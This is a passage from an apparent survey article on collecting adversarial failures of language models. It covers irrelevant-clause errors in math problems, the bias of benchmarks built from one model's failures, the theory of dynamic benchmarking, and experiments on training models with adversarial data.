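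Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores usually fell when they changed only the names and numbers in well-known problems. Critics have mainly attacked this result. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the statistical test was unsuitable, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that these falls are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The objection doesn't apply to the much larger falls caused by irrelevant clauses.

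Qu and Gomes (2026) repeated the test with better controls in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The original GSM-NoOp problems were not available, so a language model proposed new irrelevant clauses and a person chose among them. Qu and Gomes also wrote neutral clauses with the same length and numbers as the irrelevant ones. A neutral version of the kiwi problem might mention that Oliver's shirt had a number five on it. Another set of neutral clauses contained no numbers.

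| Version of the problems | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No added clause | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral clause, no number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral clause, same number | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant but tempting clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

The tempting clause lowered Llama's score by 17 points. About one point of that drop comes from the extra text and about four from the presence of a number. The remaining 12 come from what the clause appears to mean, which fits the idea that the models turn certain remarks into operations.

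The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Gemma-2-9B lost 30 points here but 57 in the original study, which used different clauses and prompts. All these models date from 2024, so the results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 make the same mistake.

**Internal evidence.** Qu and Gomes then looked for the point in Llama's computation where the mistake arises. They used *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They took problems that Llama solved with the neutral clause but not with the tempting one. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations for the tempting version's text with those for the neutral version and measured

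ρ = (ℓ* − ℓ_tempting)/(ℓ_neutral − ℓ_tempting),

where each ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the final answer and ℓ* is its value after the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement has its full effect, and 0 means it has none.

Llama has 80 layers, which process the text in order. Up to layer 22, ρ was 1, as expected, because replacing the text's activations that early is almost like asking the other question. By layer 36, ρ had fallen to 0.10, evidently because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the text, so a correction came too late.

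To interpret these layers, Qu and Gomes patched between other pairs of problems. The effect faded over the same layers, 22 to 36, when one problem required an extra operation, but dropped sharply at layer 40 when the problems differed only in their numbers. They concluded that the model determines which operations to use before it fills in the numbers, and that the tempting clause disrupts the first step. Subtracting five small kiwis would be an error of this kind.

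They also identified 297 *attention heads*, components that move information between words, that seemed to respond to the irrelevant clause. Some made the model more likely to start using the clause's number and others made it less likely. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that made it less likely corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers. But doubling the output of the heads that made it more likely also corrected 33%, when one would expect it to cause more failures. Qu and Gomes reply that they sorted the heads only by their direct effects, while doubling a head's output changes all its effects. That is reasonable, but it means the division into helpful and harmful heads is only approximate.

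Switching off all 297 heads on problems that Llama normally solved reduced its accuracy to 2%. Two annotators then read samples of the model's working without knowing which heads were off. They agreed that 91% of the failures came from wrong or missing operations. When random heads were off, the figure was 10%, and most errors were misreadings or arithmetic slips. In one problem, fog covers another 3 miles of a 42-mile-wide city every 398 minutes. With the 297 heads off, the model answered that the fog would take 398 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads off, it set up the right calculation but its answer was off by two minutes.

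This is good evidence that these heads help choose the operations. The evidence would be stronger if the random heads had come from the same layers, since disabling almost any large group of heads there might have a similar effect.

Qu and Gomes say their findings reconcile Mirzadeh and colleagues' results with evidence that models solve problems in orderly stages. But a model could have an orderly stage for choosing operations and still choose them by matching remarks to examples from its training. Activation patching shows where the mistake arises, but not why a remark about small kiwis leads the model to subtract. Finding out why would require searching the training data for problems where similar remarks call for subtraction, or training models with and without such problems.

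### Explanations people can use

A writer's explanation of a failure is the easiest to understand and takes almost no effort to collect. It is most useful as a hypothesis to test, because nothing links it to the model's behaviour. Tags let people summarise a large collection in a few numbers, but tagging the Adversarial NLI items took one expert several hundred hours, and the tags describe the questions more than the model.

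Testing a model on controlled variants of an input produces a readable, testable claim, such as "this model often subtracts a quantity that doesn't matter". Anyone who can query the model can check the claim, even if the model is closed. However, the claim covers only inputs similar to the ones tested, and two different mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

Internal evidence can separate such mechanisms, but it is much less readable. A list of 297 attention heads means nothing to most people until a researcher describes what the heads do, and that description is itself an interpretation. Qu and Gomes made their description more convincing by having people read the model's mistakes without knowing which heads were switched off. A writer without access to the weights can't run this test, but can still use the explanation to predict which new questions the model will get wrong, and then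 ask them.

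## Why a set of found failures is a poor yardstick for comparing models

In a 2022 talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Sam Bowman, who led the work on the SNLI corpus, argued against ranking models by their scores on questions that other models failed. This ranking is a natural next step once people have collected a few hundred verified failures. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, lists the dataset by Nie and colleagues as a benchmark.

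In the talk, Bowman called collecting failures a promising way to gather training data, analyse how a model behaves and compare the robustness of a known set of models. But Bowman objected to turning the failures into a fixed test for later models. An abstract in the workshop's proceedings, *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), calls it "essentially impossible" to build a usable test that way.

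The argument runs as follows:

1. The set contains only items that one specific model failed.
2. It therefore over-represents that model's weaknesses, along with items whose answer is debatable.
3. It leaves out abilities that the model already has.
4. So scores on the set don't rank models by overall ability.

The set keeps only questions the target model answered wrongly, and how much this distorts it depends on the target. Bartolo and colleagues point out that an ordinary dataset is the limiting case in which the target always answers wrongly, so every question is kept. The better the target, the more questions are rejected and the less the remaining ones resemble the original task.

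Debatable items get into the set because a model can "fail" them by choosing a reasonable answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. If the answer key has "no", the item joins the set only if the target model answers "yes". The key therefore disagrees with the target on every debatable item in the set, and another model can gain marks just by favoring different reasonable answers. Items with wrong answer keys accumulate in the same way, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam.

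Abilities that the set doesn't test are harder to notice. In *Beat the AI*, for example, questions that required a comparison almost disappeared when people wrote questions to fool BERT. A new model that was very bad at comparisons would lose almost no points on that set.

Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives. A developer can top the ranking with a model that makes fewer errors than the target, or with one that is no better and makes just as many errors on different questions. One way to build the second kind would be to avoid any training data that the target had used.

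### A worked example

Suppose a target model faces 100 questions. It always answers 60 correctly, always fails 20, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right, so its accuracy is 70%. Writers try each question once and keep the ones the model misses, which are the 20 consistent failures and about 10 of the uncertain questions, or about 30 in all.

When the target takes this new test, it fails the 20 again and gets about half of the 10 guesses right, so it scores about 5 out of 30, or 17%. A second model is also 70% accurate, but its errors are independent of the target's. The 30 questions are no harder for this model than any others, so it scores about 70%, which is 53 points above the target even though the two models are equally good.

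The test can also reverse the models' ranking. Suppose the target's developers fix half of its consistent failures and change nothing else. The improved model is 80% accurate on the full 100 questions. On the test, it gets the 10 repaired questions and about 5 of the guesses right, for a score of about 50%.

| Model | All 100 questions | The 30 kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 17% |
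| Improved target | 80% | 50% |
| Unrelated model | 70% | 70% |
| Weaker unrelated model | 55% | 55% |

The improved target is the best of the four and comes third. It loses even to a model that is 25 points less accurate.

Real models' errors aren't independent, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. A real second model would probably score between 17% and 70%, depending on how much its errors overlap with the target's. But the test score alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from overlap and how much from ability.

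A low absolute score on a failure set also can't show that a model lacks the ability in question. Bowman notes that the same procedure would work on people, since anyone who ever makes a mistake or a debatable judgement could score 0% on a test made up of those items. He worries that researchers who treat low scores as proof of inability will understate what models can do, and that the people who run these systems will then stop listening to researchers' other warnings.

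### Tests with 18 models

A group that included Bowman measured these effects. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, worked mainly with AFLite, a program that removes easy questions from an existing dataset. No person writes anything new. Their version works in four steps:

1. Train a model on a small part of the task's training data and use it to turn every question into a list of numbers.
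2. Train 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the training questions, using only these lists, and have them all answer the test questions.
3. Discard each test question that at least 75% of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a pass removes few of them.

Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets in this way, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and then tested all 18 models on each result. The filtered sets were harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI inference test, but when the strongest model was the filter, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

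The rankings changed with the choice of filter, especially on the two inference datasets. On the two datasets of commonsense questions, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. When a model was tested on data filtered using that same model, it usually fell several places from its rank on the full dataset, and it never rose. The only models that didn't fall were the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

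Phang and colleagues attribute part of the instability to noise. If the filter leaves only questions that are very hard for every model, all the models score close to chance, and a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. But noise would move models up as often as down, so it doesn't explain why they do worst on the sets they were used to filter.

The filter also tended to keep items that people disagreed on. Five crowdworkers had labelled each inference item, and the datasets included only items on which at least three agreed, so agreement could range from 60% to 100%. It averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI test and about 91% on the items that the filter removed in its first pass, but only 73.2% on those that survived the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that such items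 could still be useful if models had to predict how people's answers are split, but a single correct label per item doesn't allow that.

The evidence on human-written questions is more limited but consistent with this. Phang and colleagues trained the models on ordinary inference data and tested them on Adversarial NLI. On rounds two and three, most models scored at about chance, though the largest did better. RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored well below chance. Random guessing would have scored higher, so RoBERTa's score must partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. But only two of the 18 models had been targets for human writers, and Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

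A later abstract with the same title (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds a third method, the word-swapping program TextFooler. All three could produce harder tests, and all raised the same worry about unstable rankings. The finding about annotator disagreement applies only to AFLite.

Some adversarial sets do seem to separate good models well. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) fitted one item response model to 29 datasets. For each question, they calculated how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with skill at the best model's level. A steep slope means that the question can distinguish that model from a slightly better one. Quoref, which people wrote with a model in the loop, and HellaSwag, which a program filtered against models, were among the three best datasets by this measure. The ordinary SNLI and MNLI datasets were among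 the worst, because strong models already answered nearly everything correctly.

This is evidence against the broad claim that adversarial sets can't compare models. Both datasets date from 2019, and the best model in the study was newer, so a set built against one generation of models may work reasonably well for comparing the next. But adversarial selection doesn't guarantee this. WinoGrande, which was filtered with AFLite, was difficult for all the models. And even if a question separates models sharply, the dataset as a whole can omit half the skills the task requires.

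### Attempts to repair the set

**Several target models.** Writers can work against a varied group of models instead of one, as Kiela and colleagues recommend. Suppose that each question in the worked example goes at random to one of two targets. Both are 70% accurate and have the same pattern of sure answers and guesses, but on unrelated questions. Each scores 17% on the half of the set made up of its own failures and 70% on the other half, or about 43% overall. The two targets correctly come out equal, but an unrelated third model of the same accuracy still scores 70%, so the set is now biased against both targets.

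Using more target models would reduce the advantage of models that weren't targeted if the targets' shared weaknesses also appear in future models, but Kiela and colleagues could only assume that they do. Using several targets also doesn't remove debatable items. Phang and colleagues found low annotator agreement with every strong filter they tried, so they don't expect combining filters to fix it.

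**Keeping the questions that the model got right** deals directly with the missing abilities. If the writers in the example keep all 100 questions, both models score 70%. If they use equal numbers of failures and successes, the target scores about 55% and the unrelated model still scores 70%, so some of the bias remains.

Even a complete record of attempts is a biased sample, because the writers chose what to ask while watching the target model's answers and stopped asking about things it did well. To offset this bias, researchers also need questions from people who weren't trying to fool a model.

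Researchers can check whether other models fail the same questions, which helps distinguish a shared weakness from an accident of one model's training. For example, retrained copies of the *Beat the AI* targets got some of the supposedly unanswerable questions right. Failures can transfer more readily in one direction than the other, as they did with the Quizbowl questions, so researchers have to test both directions.

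Keeping only the questions that transfer to a second model doesn't help, because those questions are then selected for fooling both models. In the example, about 9 of the 100 questions would fool both the target and a second model of the same kind. Both models would do badly on those nine, while a third, unrelated model would again score about 70%.

Scoring questions against human performance, as Sung and colleagues do with AdvScore, can identify those that skilled people can't answer reliably. This helps with some of the debatable items, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the set, because questions that nobody kept can't be scored.

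Adding new rounds of adversarial examples keeps a test difficult as models improve. But each round also targets a new model, which puts similar models at a disadvantage. Kiela and colleagues suggest scoring models on every round and on good fixed test sets, and perhaps giving older rounds less weight. The fixed sets provide most of the protection against this bias because they don't depend on any model's failures.

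In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue that searches for failures produce questions tailored to one model, which are hard to place on a common scale. They prefer questions that a model passes about half the time, because in item response theory these give the most information about its skill. That information depends on p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. This term is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.05 when p is 5%, and zero when p is zero, so by this standard the questions that a model always fails are the least useful for measurement.

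Wang and colleagues put questions on one scale by running each question 40 times on each of nine reference models and estimating its difficulty from all the results. A new model is then tested on questions of known difficulty that nobody selected for its mistakes, which avoids the main fault of a failure set. Some bias may return when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing questions, because the method then searches for new ones that that model answers correctly half the time. In the worked example, those would be the 20 guesses, on which the target scores 50% and the unrelated model 70%.

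### Fairer comparisons

Kiela and colleagues instead argue that average performance matters less than the worst case when a system does critical work. That is a reasonable priority, but a fixed failure set measures the worst case only for its target model. The unrelated model in the example scores 70% because nobody has looked for its failures, and an equally thorough search would have found 30 of them.

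The remedy is to search every model for failures. Bowman and Dahl accept competitions in which people write adversarial inputs for each of several systems, which are then compared by how hard it was to find valid failures. The same writers would spend the same time on each model, preferably in random order so that practice doesn't favour one. Failures would then be about equally hard to find in the two 70% models.

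*Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* takes a similar approach, using attacks that rewrite claims by rule. It scores both the attacks and the systems, giving credit only for rewritten claims that are correct. The system that ranked fourth on ordinary claims did better under attack than the top-ranked one. Resistance to attack is evidently different from ordinary accuracy, and a buyer might want to know both.

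To measure ordinary accuracy, Bowman recommends the slow method of deciding which kinds of language and subject matter the test should cover, paying careful workers for a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly. Failures can suggest what to cover. Bowman adds that small test sets are safer than they used to be, because tuning a model's training settings now matters much less.

This may be optimistic when models are nearly perfect. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but is much harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting it takes a hundred times as many questions, and that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. The standard formula for comparing two independent percentages gives closer to twelve times as many questions, which is still expensive. Researchers keep returning to failure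 sets despite the bias because hard questions save much of this money.

Someone could also exploit the bias deliberately. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, to lower one model's score while barely affecting the others. A ranking based on such a test would depend on which model the person preparing it chose to target.

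### How common a failure is

A verified failure proves that a weakness exists, but not how often it will matter. Writers with enough patience could find a thousand failures in a model that errs on one question in three or in one that errs on one in a million. In a determined search, Redwood's contractors needed only minutes to find a failure in the original injury classifier, yet the classifier missed almost none of the injurious sentences in a random test on ordinary stories.

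A fooling rate isn't enough to compare models either, because it measures errors only over attempts by people who were trying to cause them. Kiela and colleagues warn that even their own verified error rates aren't necessarily comparable between tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed.

The same caution applies to types of failure. If 40% of the failures in a collection involve numbers, it is tempting to conclude that the model is bad with numbers. But what matters is how often it fails when a question involves them, which is

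P(failure | numbers) = P(numbers | failure) × P(failure) / P(numbers).

Suppose the model fails 1% of all the questions people tried, and half of all the questions tried involved numbers. Numbers are involved in two-fifths of its failures, so its failure rate on those questions is 0.4 × 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.8%. The model is therefore slightly better with numbers than with everything else. Researchers can't calculate this from a collection of failures alone. They also need to keep the attempts that didn't fool the model and sort them by type.

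Finding no failures is even harder to interpret. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in a random sample of n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so 300 questions without a failure make a failure rate above 1% unlikely. This calculation covers only the kind of question sampled, and it doesn't apply to a search, because each attempt depends on the writer's ideas and the result of the previous one.

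An unsuccessful search may reflect the searchers' limitations more than the model's robustness. At the 2022 contest, only a few of the Texas team's strategies fooled the model more than half the time. Writers who didn't think of those strategies could have concluded that the model was fairly robust.

Standard tests can give false comfort in the same way. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that sentiment classifiers did well on existing stress tests, but concludes that current adversarial evaluations don't probe robustness deeply enough. On Dynabench, people had fooled earlier sentiment models with 35% of their entries. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a classifier that handles a fixed list of known tricks may still fail when people can invent new ones.

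A report of no failures therefore needs to describe the search: how many people took part, what they knew, how many attempts they made, what they could see of the model and why they stopped. Without those details, "we found no failures" could describe a search that lasted only an afternoon. "Three linguists found nothing in 40 hours with unlimited queries" gives readers some idea of how hard the model is to fool.

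## What repeated rounds of finding and fixing achieve

After writers have found some of a model's failures, developers can train a new model on them and ask the writers to search again. A mathematical analysis shows that progress can stall after three rounds with some failures remaining. In experiments, models have improved mostly on inputs like those the writers worked on.

### The loop as a mathematical model

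Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, consider questions with two possible answers, such as whether or not a text entails a statement. Let D be the distribution of the questions that matter, which specifies how often each one comes up. Every question has a correct answer, and at least one of the models that developers could train would get them all right. Developers start with ordinary data, D₀, and each round has three steps:

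1. Developers train a model on the current data.
2. Writers find every question in D that this model gets wrong.
3. Developers make the next round's data by mixing D₀ and the errors of each model so far in equal parts.

The second model therefore trains on half ordinary data and half errors of the first model. The third trains on equal parts ordinary data, errors of the first model, and errors of the second. After training, each model may still have an error rate of up to ε on its training data. The final answer to each question is the majority vote of all the models.

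Suppose first that training is perfect, so ε = 0. The second model then gets every question in its data right, including all those the first model got wrong. The third gets right everything that either of the first two got wrong. No two models are therefore wrong about the same question, so the majority vote of the three is always right.

The newest model may still make new errors, as long as they don't overlap with the old ones. Since the models' errors never overlap, their error rates can't add up to more than 100%, so at most ten models in the sequence can be wrong more than 10% of the time, though the proof doesn't show which ones.

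### Imperfect training

Now suppose that ε is above zero and, for simplicity, that D₀ is the same as D. The first model gets up to ε of all questions wrong. The second has an error rate of up to ε on its data as a whole, but its errors may all fall in one half. It could therefore get up to 2ε of all questions wrong, or fail again on up to 2ε of the first model's errors. By the same reasoning, the third could fail on up to 3ε of either earlier model's errors. This limits how often two models can be wrong about the same question:

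- first and second: ε × 2ε = 2ε²
- first and third: ε × 3ε = 3ε²
- second and third: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

The vote's error rate is at most the sum of these, 11ε². If ε is 0.1, the bound is 11%, which is no better than the first model's error rate of 10%. The bound is useful only when the models are already accurate. If ε is 0.01, it is 0.11%, about a ninth of the first model's error rate.

More rounds may not improve on this. Shirali and colleagues prove it by constructing a case where more rounds don't help. With ε = 0.1, such a case could have 800 equally common kinds of question. Each model fails 20 of them, one that every model fails and 19 that only it fails. The shared kind makes up 5% of each earlier model's errors in the training data, so a new model can keep failing it and still have an error rate of 5% on each batch of those errors, within the 10% allowed.

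Training therefore appears to succeed in every round, but all the models stay wrong about the same kind of question, so no vote among them can correct the error. That is one kind in 800, or 0.125% of questions (ε²/8). The proof has room for 20 such models and then reuses earlier ones, so the process can continue forever without the error reaching zero. This worst case shows that later rounds can fail to help, though they might still help a lot in a particular project.

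Repeated rounds can also increase the share of questions with arbitrary labels. Suppose that 5% of questions have labels no better than a coin flip, and that the model gets up to another 1% of questions wrong because its training is imperfect. Whatever it answers, it will disagree with about half of the arbitrary labels, which is 2.5% of all questions. At least 2.5 of every 3.5 errors, or 71%, then come from questions with no real answer. Those errors make up half of the next round's data, so the share of arbitrary questions in the data rises from 5% to at least 38%. The model learns little from them, and they take the place of questions it could learn from.

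Shirali and colleagues also analysed a two-level design. Developers run three rounds and treat the resulting vote as a single model. They collect that model's errors, run three more rounds with those errors in the data, then repeat this step once. A final vote combines the three results. This reduces the error rate to order ε³, or about 0.1% for ε = 0.1 if we again ignore the constant. However, the constant is 543, so the proved bound is better than the simple design's only when ε is below about 2%. The design also requires nine consecutive rounds of writing.

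The theory doesn't establish how often the bad case arises. Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on the SNLI inference corpus. They kept only items that one base model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In place of human writers, a program gave more weight to the items that each new model missed. Averaged over 100 runs with photographs and 50 with text, the vote's error rate stayed above zero however long the loop ran. Runs that resembled the bad case early on tended to end with more errors (correlations of 0.46 for photographs and 0.68 for text). These results show that the bad case can arise with real data, but they are weak evidence about large models because the networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters.

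### Where real projects differ from the theory

Real writers may never think to look for some kinds of error, so the three-round guarantee is too optimistic. The negative result still holds, because if perfect writers can't ensure progress, ordinary ones can't either. Developers also usually release their newest model instead of holding a vote among all the models they have trained, so the guarantee wouldn't cover what people use.

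Two other differences make the theory too pessimistic. It holds ε fixed, but developers keep finding better ways to train models. Nie and colleagues, for example, switched from BERT to RoBERTa after the first round of Adversarial NLI. Error rates can therefore keep falling even when further rounds have stopped helping. The theory also assumes unlimited data in every round. Real rounds collect limited data, so a fourth or tenth round may still supply examples that would belong to the first round in the theory.

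### One round, with writers assigned at random

The first large controlled test covered a single round. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had 741 crowdworkers write questions about the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions without a model. All three groups saw the same passages and wrote five questions on each. Workers earned $0.75 per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question that succeeded. Including the pilot studies, the project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

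Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the passages on which someone had fooled BERT. The first contained only the questions that fooled it. The second contained questions picked at random from everything the adversarial writers had produced, whether or not they fooled BERT. The third contained ordinary questions. All three sets had the same number of questions per passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

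| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (arithmetic on passages, also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped models with other adversarial questions but usually hurt them elsewhere. On every one of 12 outside datasets except DROP, RoBERTa did better when trained on ordinary questions than on successful adversarial ones. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six of those nine.

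RoBERTa also scored higher on all 12 datasets when trained on the random adversarial questions than when trained on the successful ones, probably because the successes leave out whatever the target model could already do. The ordinary validation set had 148 "when" questions and 220 "who" questions, compared with 50 and 159 among the successes, so BERT was evidently good at dates and people. A model trained only on the successes sees fewer examples of both. Debatable questions probably contributed too, since they are more common among the successes.

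Training on the adversarial questions together with 23,100 existing ordinary ones did less harm than training on the adversarial questions alone. On some datasets, models trained with the random adversarial set then scored within a point of those trained with the ordinary set, as on HotpotQA (53.2% against 53.9%). Adding the successful adversarial questions still gave worse results. On SearchQA, BERT scored 11.3% with the existing questions alone, 8.7% after adding the successful adversarial questions and 13.6% after adding ordinary questions instead.

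### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Eric Wallace, who had led the Quizbowl study, suspected that one round was too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference examples over 20 rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten passages. Crowdworkers wrote statements in three separate groups. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels.

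To compare the data, eight researchers wrote 1,000 test statements about the same ten passages without using a model, aiming to make them difficult and varied. They dropped 21 on which crowdworkers didn't agree clearly enough. Individual crowdworkers labelled 93.2% of the rest correctly.

Over the first four rounds, a model trained on the ordinary statements did best, but by round 20 it had fallen behind. The model trained on statements from the group with the changing target reached 84.4% accuracy by then. It made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The model trained on statements from the group with the fixed target scored in between. Writers also fooled the changing target less and less often, while the fooling rate for the fixed one stayed roughly level.

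The statements written against the changing target were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones, and their syntax grew more complex from round to round. They also contained fewer clues to the correct label. A model given only the statements, without the passages, guessed 75.4% of the labels correctly in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the data from the changing target. Varied, difficult examples may be hard to learn from in small numbers but more useful in large numbers, which would explain the slow start.

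The data also helped a newer model, ALBERT, but not as much. ALBERT scored 83.1% after training on ordinary statements and 85.8% after training on statements from the changing target.

However, the improvement didn't extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside inference tests, all three final models did about as well as the model the researchers had before the 20 rounds. By the end, each passage had almost 700 training statements, so a model could learn a lot about those passages without getting better at inference in general.

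### Fitting the theory and the experiments together

The theory's possible limit of three rounds isn't comparable with the more than four rounds that adversarial data needed to show an advantage in one experiment. The theory assumes that every round has enough data, but each round with the changing target added only about 350 statements after checking, so the early rounds were short of data. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because performance was levelling off, with their best model still almost nine points below people. This fits the prediction that progress can stall before all errors are fixed, although it doesn't show that shared errors were the cause.

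The results of Kaushik and colleagues mostly concern a source of error that the theory treats separately. When the starting data D₀ differs from the questions that matter, the bound on the vote's error rate gains a term that grows with the difference. News articles and trivia differ a lot from the openings of Wikipedia articles. In the theory, developers also keep the ordinary data in every mixture, whereas training only on successes leaves it out. The partial recovery after adding ordinary questions suggests that keeping them matters in practice.

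Both experiments used models now long out of date, but their results agree with others from that period. Three rounds of Adversarial NLI made models better at adversarial items. Redwood's retrained injury classifier became harder to fool, but it didn't catch more of the injuries in ordinary stories.

### Learning the weakness or learning the examples

Developers of current language models can also train on failures that people report, but they rarely disclose whether they have, so outsiders can only test the models on similar questions. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), 11 models were nearly perfect on well-known logic puzzles but did much worse when the researchers changed the puzzles' conditions, often to make them trivial. The models tended to repeat the original solutions, as one would expect if they had learned the original puzzles, whether or not anyone had deliberately trained them on those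 puzzles.

Models also fail on many requests similar to the car wash question. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that contain plenty of numbers but describe plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't go along with the plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight passed less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues used a strong model's failures to select the requests, so the results greatly overstate how often such errors occur in everyday use. Newer models may also do better. Still, training a model only to answer the car wash question correctly would have left most of this weakness in place.

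Teaching the models more facts probably wouldn't fix the problem either. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models often answered correctly. Changing the prompt removed much of the problem without retraining.

A more direct test is to train a model on one set of failures and then try it on a fresh set. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) does this with inference items that a language model had edited to change the correct label. Training reduced the average error rate across six kinds of edit from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original set, and from 15.0% to 12.1% on a newly generated set. The relative reduction on the new set was a little under half of that on the original, so only part of what the model learned carried over to new items.

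Other results are mixed. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), training on failures that a program had found improved two models on a test set of error-prone questions without lowering their general scores. The benefit grew up to about 150 to 200 examples and then faded, perhaps because the extra failures were too alike. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters had to work out how the rules of arithmetic had been changed. Training it on eight kinds of change barely helped with a new kind (a gain of 0.4% in one case) and often hurt (a loss of 25.5% in another).

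This may be partly because further training on a small set of examples often teaches a model less than one would expect. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models generally drew broader conclusions from information in the prompt than from the same information in training. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that models memorised new facts almost perfectly but did badly on questions that required combining them. Copying the model's internal representation of a fact to a different layer made it much more usable, so the model had stored the fact, but in the wrong place. A developer who tries to fix a two-step question by teaching the model the missing fact could therefore find that it answers a direct question about the fact but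 still gets the two-step question wrong.

But training on worked examples of reasoning can improve performance in other subjects if the examples are good, the model is strong and training lasts long enough, according to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). Even examples from a simple arithmetic game gave broad gains. Performance in other subjects first fell and then recovered, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that the training didn't generalise. These findings may help explain why small models, such as the one in *MatheMagic*, give discouraging results.

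Developers can sometimes fix the suspected cause instead of collecting more examples. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* changed how a small model represents words by adding information about spelling to each token. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4% across thousands of test questions, and the model also got better at naming the letter in a given position. The fix helped with words that nobody had singled out as failures, but the model still couldn't spell a single word backwards, a task that requires more than knowing the letters.

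Developers who do train on failures have to decide how many of each kind to include. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) presents a program that learns the mix by trial and error. After each retraining, it weighs the gain in robustness against the amount of data used and any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The program did better than simpler selection rules, though the failures were machine-generated. It also directly addresses a problem Kaushik and colleagues found, that training on questions that had fooled a model made models worse at ordinary questions.

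No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a current model on human-written adversarial inputs and then had people search it for new failures. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which tests models on questions that look like riddles but have plain answers, leaves open whether training on such questions would reduce the errors or help with anything besides riddles. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on the adversarial inputs and another on the same number of ordinary questions. Writers who hadn't seen either set would then search both copies for the same weakness in new subjects, without knowing which copy was which.

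## What a verified failure costs, and what people add to automatic search

The cost per verified, distinct failure is a better basis than the fooling rate for deciding whether to pay people to write inputs, generate them with a program, or combine the two. A method can fool the model often and still produce mostly faulty questions or expose the same mistake repeatedly.

Suppose a project makes N attempts at a cost of w each. A share f of them fool the model, and checking each of those costs c. Checkers confirm a share v, and a share d of the confirmed failures differ from one another. If the tools cost T to build, each verified, distinct failure costs

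(T + Nw + Nfc) / (Nfvd).

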